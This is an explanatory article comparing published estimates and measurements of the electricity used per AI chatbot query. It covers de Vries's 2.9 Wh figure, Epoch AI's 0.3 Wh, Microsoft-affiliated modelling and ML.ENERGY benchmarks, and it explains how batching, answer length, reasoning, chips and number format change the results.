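Hennessy expected the cost problem to last a couple of years at worst. More than three years after his interview, writers were still using the old numbers, and some had begun to average them with newer ones. *One ChatGPT query equals 7 sec of AC* (2026), published by the online privacy company Surfshark, puts a ChatGPT query at 2 Wh. That figure is the rounded average, 2.07 Wh, of Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, de Vries's 3 Wh and the 2.9 Wh the article credits to EPRI and the website BestBrokers. Dividing 2 Wh by 0.3 Wh for a Google search gives the article's claim that ChatGPT is "nearly seven times" as energy-demanding as Google Search.

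Two of the three numbers are the same estimate. EPRI took the 2.9 Wh from de Vries and measured nothing, though Surfshark describes it as a measurement that corroborates his estimate. Counting his work once would give an average of 1.65 Wh and a ratio of 5.5.

Even that average would mean little, because Epoch AI offered its 0.3 Wh as a replacement for the older 3 Wh. It argued that the older figure assumed overly long answers, and that chips and models had become more efficient since. If Epoch AI is right about a typical query, the ratio to a 2009 search is about one. If it is wrong, its figure does not belong in the average.

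Surfshark did not adjust the article's carbon figure to match. The article gives 4.32 g of CO2 per query and an intensity of 1.44 kg per kilowatt-hour, which implies 3 Wh per query. At 2 Wh, the carbon figure would be 2.88 g.

Such figures go out of date quickly. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* announces a later report, which found that the electricity used per AI task is falling rapidly, with efficiency improving at a rate "unprecedented in energy history". Data centres' total electricity demand still rose by 17 percent in 2025, as more people used AI and energy-intensive uses such as agents spread.

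## Estimates calculated from chips, servers and tokens

The 2.9 Wh behind the ten-times claim and the lower figures researchers have proposed since all came from calculations. People outside OpenAI can't measure its electricity use, so they estimate the chip time and power behind each query. These calculations list their inputs, so anyone can redo them and see which inputs matter.

### The 3,617 servers

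De Vries started from Patel and Ahmad's estimate of the servers that ChatGPT needed in early 2023 and gave each one its full rated power of 6.5 kilowatts:

3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 564,000 kWh a day

564,000 kWh ÷ 195 million requests = 2.9 Wh per request

The 195 million requests are 13 million daily users multiplied by 15 responses each. Nobody had counted the servers. Patel and Ahmad worked out how many it would take to handle that many responses, on these assumptions:

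- a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, all of them active
- 2,000 tokens per response and a sequence length of 4,000
- 8-bit precision
- chips working at twice the utilisation of FasterTransformer, Nvidia's software for running language models
- servers standing idle half the time

The number of servers was calculated from the number of requests, so a wrong guess about ChatGPT's popularity doesn't change the estimated energy per request. With twice as many users, the calculation would have given twice as many servers and the same 2.9 Wh per request.

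The estimate therefore depends on chip time. Each server holds eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, for a total of 28,936. Dividing a day of their time among 195 million requests gives 12.8 GPU-seconds per request. At a dollar per GPU-hour, that costs 0.36 cents, which matches Patel and Ahmad's figure per query. Each GPU's share of a server's 6.5 kilowatts is about 812 watts, so 12.8 GPU-seconds use 2.9 Wh.

Half of the 12.8 seconds is idle time, but de Vries assumed full power throughout. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a newer H100 server draws 2.7 kW when idle and 11.3 kW at its peak. If ChatGPT's A100 servers also idled at about a quarter of full power, otherwise the same assumptions would give 1.8 Wh per request instead of 2.9, excluding cooling.

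### One second of an H100

In February 2025 Epoch AI made a new estimate for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. It skipped the servers and began with the arithmetic in one answer:

500 tokens × 2 operations × 100 billion active parameters = 100 trillion operations

100 trillion ÷ 989 trillion a second = 0.1 seconds of an H100 at full speed

0.1 seconds ÷ 10 percent utilisation = 1 second

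1 second × 1,500 watts × 70 percent = 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh

The 1,500 watts cover more than the chip, which is rated at 700 watts. A server with eight H100s can draw 1,275 watts per GPU, and the data centre adds another 10 to 20 percent. The 70 percent comes from experiments at Microsoft's Azure cloud business, in which GPUs answering a steady stream of requests typically drew 60 to 80 percent of their rated power.

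Epoch AI deliberately chose high values for several inputs. Its best guess was that GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, but it used 400 billion and assumed that a quarter were active. It also assumed 500 tokens per answer, although the average in a large set of chatbot conversations was about 260. With 50 billion active parameters and 260 tokens, the same calculation gives about 0.08 Wh. Less favourable assumptions about model size, answer length and utilisation give between 1 and 4 Wh.

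The 10 percent utilisation is the least certain input. Epoch AI supported it with the price of Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available Meta model that many competing companies host. At full speed, an H100 rented for $2 an hour could generate a million tokens for 22 cents. The hosts charged $3.50 on average, about 16 times as much. If they made no profit, their chips were running at about 6 percent of full speed, and if they made a profit, the percentage was higher. Ten percent is a reasonable estimate from that evidence, but Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model and Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o is a mixture of experts, a difference that matters a lot.

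Reasoning models use more energy per answer because their answers are longer. In an informal test with five questions, Epoch AI got an average of 540 tokens from GPT-4o and about 1,400 from OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. With the same number of active parameters as GPT-4o, a model would use about 0.8 Wh for a 1,400-token answer.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

The table sets the two calculations side by side.

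| | Patel and Ahmad, de Vries (2023) | Epoch AI (2025) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion | 1.75 |
| Operations per answer | 700 trillion | 100 trillion | 7 |
| Chip time | 12.8 s (A100) | 1.0 s (H100) | 12.7 |
| Power per chip | 812 W | 1,050 W | 0.77 |
| Energy | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 9.8 |

Answer length accounts for a factor of four in chip time, and model size for another 1.75. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from chip speed and utilisation, whose effects partly offset each other. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100 at 16-bit precision. But the 12.8 seconds imply that the A100s reached about 17 percent of their top speed, including idle time, while Epoch AI assumed only 10 percent. At 17 percent, Epoch AI's estimate would have been about 0.17 Wh.

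Power narrows the gap slightly, because the H100 draws more and only Epoch AI counted cooling.

This split covers only output tokens. Epoch AI interprets the sequence length of 4,000 as input, which would make the older workload even larger and the A100s' implied utilisation higher.

The two estimates differ mostly in the answer length they assume. By Epoch AI's method, a 2,000-token answer from GPT-4o would use 1.2 Wh. Epoch AI is right that the older estimate's main fault is assuming answers of that length, which is far too long for a typical chat reply.

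### Long inputs

The 0.3 Wh estimate leaves out the energy used to process the input. That is reasonable for a line or two of text, but not for an uploaded document. Epoch AI estimates that a query would use around 2.5 Wh with 10,000 input tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh with 100,000 tokens, or roughly 200 pages.

Ten times as much text takes about 16 times as much energy because of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the input. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so for long texts attention outgrows the rest of the computation.

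The estimate for very long inputs is probably too high. If energy use rose with the square of input length, an input of a million tokens would take about 4,000 Wh, 100 times as much as one of 100,000. Google has offered context windows of one to two million tokens since its Gemini 1.5 models, and Epoch AI concludes that the company must have found a more efficient method. Epoch AI doesn't know whether OpenAI has done the same. Even so, adding one magazine article to a chatbot query is enough to bring its energy use back up to nearly 3 Wh.

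### Why batching dominates the result

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the energy of each operation inside the chip instead of the chip's power draw. For an H100, it uses 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per arithmetic operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit moved from memory.

Utilisation is hard to guess, and the energy per answer depends heavily on how many people a chip serves at once. For a model with 100 billion active parameters stored at 16 bits each, the arithmetic for one token uses about 0.1 joules, while reading the parameters from memory uses about 19 joules. If the chip served one person, reading the parameters 500 times for a 500-token answer would use 2.6 Wh, nearly as much as the old ChatGPT figure. With 50 people in the batch, each person's share would fall to 0.05 Wh.

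Vartziotis and colleagues model a standard query of 500 input and 500 output tokens as if it ran alone. They account for shared memory reads with a correction factor they fitted to published measurements. They count only the GPU's energy, not that of the rest of the server or the cooling.

They also use six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as Epoch AI. Six is the usual figure for training, which requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, but answering a question needs only the forward pass. The fitted factors may offset some of the excess. The researchers offer their method for comparing models, not as a substitute for measurement.

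### Microsoft's model

Oviedo and colleagues avoid guessing utilisation by starting from the speed that servers reach in benchmarks. *Joule*, the journal that had carried de Vries's commentary, published their paper in 2026. Their equation for one query is:

*E* = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × (*P* × *L* ÷ *TPS*) × (1 ÷ *α*)

*P* is the server's power in kilowatts, *L* is the length of the answer in tokens, and *TPS* is the total number of tokens per second the server delivers to all its users. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. The last term, *α*, represents future gains in efficiency and equals one for present-day estimates.

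At 70 percent of its maximum power, a server with eight H100s draws 7.14 kW. In one benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B, such a server generated 3,662 tokens a second. At that speed, and with a PUE of 1.2, a 2,000-token answer uses 1.3 Wh. But Oviedo and colleagues list another benchmark of the same model, on the same kind of server and with the same text lengths, that reached only 2,050 tokens a second. At that speed, the answer uses 2.3 Wh.

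Epoch AI's guess of 10 percent utilisation looks reasonable for a large dense model, if a little low. At 8-bit precision, the faster benchmark reached about 19 percent of the chips' top speed and the slower one about 10 percent.

The share of top speed that Epoch AI assumes looks much too high for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same 37 billion active parameters as DeepSeek-V3. Ten H100s running DeepSeek-R1 produced 1,300 tokens a second, about half a percent of their top speed. With that assumption, Epoch AI's method ranks DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B in the opposite order from the estimates by Oviedo and colleagues. For a 300-token answer, Epoch AI's method would give about 0.7 Wh for Llama and 0.07 Wh for DeepSeek-R1. The medians that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for short answers are 0.39 Wh for Llama and 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek-R1.

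The benchmark speeds are better evidence because they reflect the time the chips spend fetching parameters and exchanging data. If GPT-4o is a mixture of experts, as Epoch AI assumed, its servers may have run well below 10 percent of their peak computing speed, and its queries may have used more than 0.3 Wh. But the DeepSeek benchmarks date from the first half of 2025, when software for serving such models was still new.

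To go from one answer to a whole range, Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of three inputs:

- The length of the answer has a median of 300 tokens for ordinary queries, with the middle half between 129 and 618. The input is always 500 tokens.
- The server's power centres on 70 percent of its maximum and mostly lies between 40 and 90 percent.
- PUE mostly lies between 1.05 and 1.40.

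They estimated the speed for each combination from a curve fitted to the benchmarks. For the three models with more than 200 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra), the pooled median was 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The medians for smaller models were much lower, at 0.09 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.06 Wh for Mistral's mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8x22B.

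The range from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh mostly reflects differences in answer length, so it shouldn't be read as the margin of error around the median of 0.31 Wh. Each draw uses a fixed server speed for a given model and length, so the range leaves out uncertainty about that speed. The two Llama benchmarks differ by a factor of 1.8, which suggests that the median itself could be off by about that much.

The median of 0.31 Wh also leaves out idle machines and the network between servers. Oviedo and colleagues apply their fleet multiplier of 1.31 only when they calculate totals. Applying it to a single query would raise the median to about 0.41 Wh.

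The estimates for long queries, such as those to reasoning models, use a median answer length of 5,000 tokens. The median energy rises to 3.91 Wh per query, with the middle half of estimates between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh, and the figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 10.6 Wh. These figures are probably too low because the fitted curve holds server speed constant beyond the lengths in the benchmarks, while real servers slow down as the stored results for each request grow.

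Oviedo and colleagues used *α* to estimate how far improvements already close to production could reduce the energy use of an ordinary query. Taken separately, better hardware would cut the median from 0.31 to 0.16 Wh, better serving software to 0.11 Wh, and more efficient models to 0.08 Wh. They expect all three together to cut it eight- to twentyfold. These are projections from published speed-ups, and some of the techniques overlap.

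### Earlier figures that the model contradicts

Oviedo and colleagues conclude that several well-known figures are 4 to 20 times too high. They name the 2.9 Wh figure, two figures from the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, and one from AI Energy Score, a benchmark project backed by Hugging Face and the software company Salesforce. They adjusted the IEA and AI Energy Score figures to 8-bit precision before comparing them.

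| Earlier figure | Model | Earlier estimate | Oviedo and colleagues' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries | ChatGPT in 2023 | 2.9 Wh | 0.31 Wh | 9 |
| AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 11 |
| IEA | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 Wh | 0.06 Wh | 21 |
| IEA | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 Wh | 0.63 Wh | 3.6 |

They give the same reason for all four, that the earlier work assumed no batching and no specialised serving software. This objection to the IEA and AI Energy Score figures is convincing because much of the energy goes into reading parameters that a batch could share.

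The 2.9 Wh estimate appears to assume batching. Patel and Ahmad assumed that OpenAI's chips performed twice as well as they would with Nvidia's own serving software. They also assumed 17 percent utilisation, which is higher than Epoch AI's figure, and chips could hardly reach that utilisation without batching. The estimate is too high for a typical chat because it assumes long answers and older chips and counts idle servers at full power. The Microsoft equation gives 1.3 to 2.3 Wh for a 2,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B.

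### A newer calculation with six kinds of task

In November 2026 Garland and Heneghan published a model that combines the two approaches. It counts operations, as Epoch AI did, and also the data that has to move from memory, and whichever takes longer sets the speed. They assumed chips reach 40 percent of their top arithmetic speed, and fitted the memory efficiency, 43 percent, to six of Nvidia's published speed tests. They modeled the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

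Since no company says how its leading models are built, the simulations use four stand-ins modelled on open systems (Mistral Large 3, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3) and cover six kinds of request. In the simulations, an ordinary chat request uses a median of 0.14 Wh and a mean of 0.26 Wh. Reasoning tasks average 1.6 Wh, and deep problem solving averages 5.5 Wh.

The median for the whole mixture is 0.297 Wh and the mean is 0.797 Wh. Both depend on the share of each kind of request, which Garland and Heneghan chose and describe as illustrative, so the figures for each task are more useful.

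Garland and Heneghan's overall median is very close to the 0.3 Wh from Epoch AI and the 0.31 Wh from Oviedo and colleagues. Garland and Heneghan did not tune their model to match any company's energy figure, but they took the 70 percent power level, the PUE range and the 1.31 multiplier from Oviedo and colleagues. Both teams also relied on speed tests of Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software, and the 70 percent in all three calculations comes largely from the same Azure experiments. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

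### The 0.6 Wh figure and the longer queries of 2026

In July 2026 Ostrovsky's guide for Epoch AI estimated that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses around 0.6 Wh, twice the organisation's 2025 figure of 0.3 Wh. The guide gives no worked calculation, but it puts a response at about 100 trillion operations, the same as in the 2025 estimate, so the increase probably doesn't come from more computation per response. Unlike the 2025 figure, the 0.6 Wh includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. If running the model still takes 0.3 Wh, development accounts for the other 0.3 Wh.

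The 2025 article gives Epoch AI's estimate that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or 44 to 55 gigawatt-hours. Spread over nine months of use at a billion messages a day, that energy comes to roughly 0.16 to 0.20 Wh per message.

Development includes experiments and abandoned models as well as the final training run. At the three companies for which Ostrovsky shows figures, including OpenAI, the final run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. Assigning all the research and development energy to chat messages would add more than 0.6 Wh to each one, but the same research also serves paying customers and software developers. A share of 0.3 Wh per message is therefore plausible, but it depends on an accounting choice that the guide does not explain.

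This matters when comparing the 0.6 Wh with a search, because the closest thing to development in Google's 0.3 Wh is building the search index.

Estimates made in 2026 also assume longer queries. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models general use as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It bases this on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where the average is about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Epoch AI rounded up to match a common benchmark size. For agents, it uses 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens and the same 1,000 output tokens.

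Much of an 8,000-token input consists of earlier messages, documents, search results or code that software adds to the user's question. OpenRouter's customers also include many developers, so its average probably overstates what a casual ChatGPT user sends. The 500 input tokens in the Microsoft model are closer to a short chat.

By the 2025 method, a query with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out would use about 2 Wh. The newer article estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can deliver about 400,000 output tokens a second for such queries with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. If the rack draws an assumed 120 kilowatts, each query would use about 0.08 Wh before cooling.

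That speed, in tokens per chip, is more than 40 times that of the DeepSeek-R1 benchmark, despite the longer input. Newer chips account for some of the difference, as do techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Some of the difference is probably due to an optimistic estimate, since Epoch AI found that its theoretical model, before correction, overestimated the speed of real experiments by a factor of five on average. At a fifth of the speed, the query would use about 0.4 Wh.

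### What outsiders have to guess

All of these calculations rely on substitutes for the systems people use. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, and Epoch AI's likely range of 100 to 400 billion parameters would by itself change the result fourfold. Epoch AI says little is known about how today's closed models are built or how they differ from Kimi K2.6. Garland and Heneghan's four stand-ins need from 8 to 32 GPUs just to fit in memory.

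Companies don't disclose their traffic either. In the benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues collected, Llama 3.1 405B delivers 3,662 tokens a second when queries have 500 tokens in and 2,000 out, but only 579 when they have 5,000 in and 500 out. A query with the longer input would use about 2 Wh on the same server, several times the model's median of 0.39 Wh. Whether a company's average query is closer to the first kind or the second depends on how many of its users upload documents or run agents.

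Outsiders also do not know which chips answer a given query. Epoch AI assumed H100s but thought OpenAI might still be using some A100s and would eventually move to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Oviedo and colleagues cite tests in which a Blackwell chip was 2.8 to 3.4 times as fast as an H100. Outsiders do not know the batch sizes either.

Garland and Heneghan tested their model on 13 benchmarks not used to fit it, and it predicted the speed to within a factor of two in 12 of them. Those benchmarks ran open models on known machines with known text lengths. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on ChatGPT, because the company has not published the corresponding details.

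## Measurements on test machines: model size, answer length and hardware

Researchers can measure the energy use of any open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters the public can download. They load the model onto a server, send it a fixed set of prompts and record the energy the chips use. By changing one input to the calculations at a time, they can see how much each one matters.

### How the metering works

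The most detailed public results come from ML.ENERGY, a benchmark project at the University of Michigan. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which uses software called Zeus to measure the energy use of each GPU. The industry benchmark MLPerf Power instead requires a power analyser connected to the machine, which people who rent cloud servers can't set up.

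To find the energy of one answer in a batch, ML.ENERGY submits all its test prompts together, which fills the batch to the maximum size the researchers have set. It discards the start and the end of the run, when the batch is smaller, and keeps the "steady state" in between. The energy per answer is then:

energy per answer = (steady-state energy ÷ steady-state tokens) × average tokens per answer

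In a chat test on a B200, the Nvidia chip that followed the H100, Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token. Its answers averaged 627 tokens, which comes to about 95 joules, or 0.026 Wh, per answer.

Researchers keep the prompts, model, number and type of chips, number format and serving software fixed during a run. For their 2026 study, Chung and colleagues ran 46 models in 1,858 configurations. The chat prompts came from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the reasoning prompts were graduate-level science questions.

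ML.ENERGY measures only the GPUs' energy use. The team estimates that GPUs draw 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power, so a figure for the whole facility would be roughly 1.4 to 2 times as high.

The 2025 tests metered power directly. Assuming that a chip draws its full rated power overstated the energy use of nearly every model, by a factor of 4.1 in the worst case, a small coding model on an H100. Chips draw well below their rated power while language models generate text.

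### Model size

Oviedo and colleagues list results from version 3.0 of ML.ENERGY's leaderboard. The median chat answer used 0.04 Wh with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.21 Wh with Llama 3.1 405B. Answers from both models averaged a little over 360 tokens. The larger model has 5.8 times as many parameters and used about five times as much energy. But the comparison probably favours the larger model, because it ran at 8-bit precision and the smaller one at 16-bit.

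Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025), in *From Prompts to Power*, report more than 32,500 measurements across 155 model architectures. For 300-token answers at 16-bit precision, they got 0.08 Wh with the smaller Llama model and 0.35 Wh with the 70B model, a ratio of 4.4. The two teams agree fairly well on this ratio, but their figures for the 70B model differ by a factor of two.

MIT Technology Review's 2025 series on AI's energy footprint used measurements by the Michigan team. Masley's blog post *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* quotes the main results. The GPUs used 57 joules per answer with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 3,353 joules with Llama 3.1 405B. The magazine doubled both figures, to 114 and 6,706 joules, to allow for cooling and other equipment.

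The figures for the two models therefore have the same measurement boundary if both are doubled or both are undoubled. Either way, the large model used 59 times as much energy as the small one and had 50 times as many parameters. Dividing the large model's doubled figure, 6,706, by the small model's undoubled 57 would give 118, twice the true ratio.

The magazine's figure for the large model, 3,353 joules (0.93 Wh) for the GPUs, is more than four times the 0.21 Wh that the same team later published on the leaderboard for the same model, also for GPUs alone. Neither source explains the difference, but number format, batch size, serving software and answer length could all have contributed. Such a large gap for one model and one laboratory is a good reason to distrust any single test-machine figure quoted without its settings.

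Parameter counts predict energy less well for mixture-of-experts models. In the 2026 study, Qwen 3 30B A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, needed 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense 32B model from the same family, even though the difference in active parameters is tenfold. The 235B version uses 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the dense 32B model, but it needed more energy per token because its parameters fill the memory of several GPUs.

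### Answer length, and reasoning switched on and off

Longer answers raise energy use far more than larger models do. On B200 chips, DeepSeek-R1 used a median of 7.45 Wh per query on ML.ENERGY's reasoning problems, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. That is 35 times the chat figure for Llama 3.1 405B, with answers 31 times as long. The 2.9 Wh per query in the ten-times claim falls between these two energy figures.

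Answer length does not fully explain differences in energy use, even on the same kind of chip. The leaderboard also lists DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, at 3.32 Wh for answers averaging 8,968 tokens. R1's answers were 26 percent longer but used 2.2 times the energy. The servers probably ran with different batch sizes. Chung and colleagues found that R1 on eight B200s was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fit in memory, so smaller batches make it less efficient.

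Qwen 3 32B can run with reasoning on or off, which allows a comparison within one model. The table shows the 2026 study's results on a single B200.

| Qwen 3 32B | Chat, reasoning off | Science problems, reasoning on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per answer | 95 J (0.026 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) | 23 |

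The long answers had 11 times as many tokens and took 2.1 times as much energy per token, which together give the 23-fold increase. The researchers also ran the chat test with a batch of 128. At equal batch sizes, the long answers still took 1.5 times as much energy per token, because the chip has to reread a growing store of intermediate results. The smaller batch in the original long-answer test accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

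Across all the models in the study, a chat answer used an average of 184 joules and a reasoning problem 4,625 joules, a ratio of 25. These ratios do not isolate the effect of the switch, because the science questions were much harder than the chat prompts and would have led any model to write longer answers.

A second result comes closer to testing the effect of turning reasoning on. In December 2025 AI Energy Score published tests of 40 open models on 1,000 written prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that models with reasoning used 30 times more power on average than models without it or with it turned off ("power" here must mean energy, since the figure covers a fixed set of prompts). That average still mixes different models, and it depends on how short the ordinary answers are. According to Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, another group of researchers found that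 standard models needed 37.7 tokens per question and that reasoning models added 543.5, making the total 15 times as large. Adding the same 543.5 tokens to a 600-token chat answer would less than double its length.

A factor of 20 to 30 is a fair summary of these tests, but it poorly predicts the energy used for any one question, because a reasoning model that gives a short answer to a simple question may use little more energy than an ordinary model.

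### Newer chips and shorter numbers

Comparing two chips fairly is difficult because a slow, efficient setup on one may use less energy than a fast, wasteful setup on the other. Chung and colleagues therefore limited the wait between tokens, to 50 or 100 milliseconds for example, and compared each chip's most efficient setup within that limit. The B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35 percent.

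The B200 used from 82 percent less energy than the H100 to 53 percent more. Most of the cases where the H100 used less were at the strictest time limit. In one of them, a small Qwen mixture of experts could run in batches of 128 on a pair of H100s but only 64 on a single B200.

Oviedo and colleagues convert DeepSeek-R1's 7.45 Wh to an H100 equivalent of 20.9 Wh by multiplying by 2.8, a Blackwell chip's speed advantage. Using the median energy saving instead would give about 11.5 Wh, and using the largest saving in the study, for a large Qwen reasoning model, would give about 41 Wh. The converted figure is therefore reliable to no better than a factor of two.

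Moving from the A100 to the H100 helped small models less. In the Michigan team's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, some of the setups with the best trade-off between speed and energy used A100s and others used H100s. Generating text depends mostly on memory, so the H100 was not much faster and did not draw much more power.

Number format is the other common way to save energy. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it takes and makes the arithmetic faster, but it adds conversion steps. The 2026 study compared the two formats with batches of the same size:

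| Requests in the batch | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy with 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | 30 percent more |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | 1 percent more |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | 11 percent less |

Oviedo and colleagues assume a much bigger saving. They divide 16-bit measurements by 1.7, the average speedup Nvidia reports, to make them comparable with 8-bit ones, whereas an 11 percent saving corresponds to dividing by 1.12. The 8-bit format can save more than 11 percent when the memory it frees allows a larger batch, which tests at equal batch sizes do not measure. But there is little reason to expect any saving in a test that runs only one request at a time. The 8-bit equivalent of 1.01 Wh that they derive from AI Energy Score's 1.72 Wh is therefore probably too low, so the two benchmarks disagree by more than their comparison suggests.

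Lower precision can also make a model's answers worse. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 studies of ways to save energy and reports that researchers often evaluate the trade-off between energy, speed and accuracy inconsistently.

### Batching and a fortyfold disagreement

Batch size matters more than any other server setting. In the 2026 tests, increasing it cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

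Memory often limits the gain from larger batches. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B fits on one H100, but with room for a batch of only 64. Two H100s have room for a batch of 2,048, and their lowest energy figure was 68 percent below the single chip's. But when the batch size stayed the same, adding chips almost always increased energy use.

Slower answers allow larger batches, which can reduce the energy used per answer. In 2025, Chung and colleagues calculated how much energy a chatbot running Llama 3.1 8B could save by generating text no faster than people read. They set a minimum speed of ten tokens, or about 7.5 words, per second. The most efficient setup that met this minimum used 44 percent less energy per answer than the fastest setup.

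Two older and better-known measurements did not use batching. In 2022, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat metered BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters, as it answered requests from the public on a cloud server, and found that it used 3.96 Wh per request. AI Energy Score tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which used 1,720 Wh for 1,000 prompts, or 1.72 Wh each. Oviedo and colleagues call this model Llama 3.1 70B, while Luccioni and colleagues, who include two leaders of AI Energy Score, list it as Llama 3 70B.

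| Test | Model | How the server handled requests | Energy per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 176 billion parameters | One at a time, as they arrived | 3.96 Wh |
| AI Energy Score | Llama, 70 billion parameters | One at a time | 1.72 Wh |
| ML.ENERGY | Llama 3.1 70B | Full batches | 0.04 Wh |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 43, although both count only GPU energy for models of the same size. A threefold to fivefold gain from batching is too small to explain the difference. But the smallest batch in the comparison of number formats was already eight requests, so the measured gain probably leaves out most of the saving between one request and eight, where sharing helps most. The calculation from memory reads in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* implies a gain of nearly fiftyfold between one user and fifty.

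Other differences probably widened the gap. AI Energy Score ran its models without the specialised serving software that ML.ENERGY uses. Its figure is a mean, while ML.ENERGY's is a median. The prompts also differed, and the answers probably differed in length.

The rest of AI Energy Score's results fit the same explanation. Google's Gemma 7B used 18.9 Wh per 1,000 prompts, so the Llama model, with ten times as many parameters, used 91 times as much energy. Models of 70 billion parameters usually need several GPUs at 16-bit precision. When those GPUs handle only one request at a time, they are idle most of the time but still draw power.

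There is a reasonable case for testing models with one request at a time. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* promises a uniform framework for comparing models on specific tasks, much like energy labels on appliances. Sending every model one request at a time prevents anyone from improving a score by tuning the server. It also resembles the way people run models on their own computers, though Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, points out that running them locally usually takes more energy per token than using a data centre.

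Chung and colleagues, like Oviedo and colleagues, object that testing one request at a time inflates the energy figure. Testing this way can also put models in the wrong order. Microsoft's Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, but it can use less energy in large batches because Mini stores three times as much intermediate data and runs out of memory sooner. A company comparing them by single-request scores could easily pick the less efficient one.

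ML.ENERGY's approach errs in the other direction. Its servers always have a full queue, and many of its published results come from whichever setup used the least energy. Few services run like that all day. In their 2025 paper, the Michigan researchers wrote that the other benchmarks are not wrong and serve different purposes. That seems right, as long as people use each figure for its purpose. The 1.72 Wh result is a poor guide to a busy chatbot's energy use, and 0.04 Wh is too low for a service that few people use. BLOOM's 3.96 Wh is realistic for a service like that because the meter kept running between requests.

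### Images and video

A request for an image or a video clip also counts as a query. Most image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each of several dozen steps. Each step runs the whole model, so energy use rises with the number of steps and the size of the image.

MIT Technology Review reported that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium used 1,141 joules (0.32 Wh) of GPU energy to make a standard image, or 0.63 Wh after the magazine's usual doubling. With 50 steps, the doubled figure rose to 1.22 Wh. The number of steps can matter more than model size. In the 2026 study, an image model with 1.5 billion parameters used more energy than one with 8.1 billion, largely because it took 50 steps and the larger model took 28.

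Generating video takes far more energy. Chung and colleagues measured between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules (7 to 322 Wh) per clip on B200s, depending on the model, the resolution and the number of frames. The magazine reported 3.4 million joules (944 Wh) for a five-second clip from a newer model. An older version of that model used 109,000 joules.

In the magazine's example of a day's AI use, someone asks 15 questions, generates 10 images and makes three short videos, using 2.9 kWh in total. Masley calculated that the questions took about 29 Wh, the images 12 Wh and the videos 2,832 Wh. The average over those 28 queries would be about 100 Wh, but none of them used close to that amount. Masley noted that many readers doubted the video figure, which comes from a single model, but even at a tenth of that amount, video would account for most of the total.

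Text answers also take more energy when the user uploads images or video. In the most efficient setups, Qwen models with image input used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text-only ones, and those with video input used 1.3 to 15 times as much. For the smallest model, much of the increase came from the server's CPUs, which could not prepare the images fast enough to keep the GPU busy.

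### What a test machine leaves out

Researchers can only test models they can load. Luccioni and colleagues found that 84 percent of tokens on OpenRouter in May 2025 went through models whose developers had disclosed neither energy data nor anything that would allow an outside estimate. Companies with closed models can submit them to AI Energy Score, but Luccioni told MIT Technology Review that few had done so.

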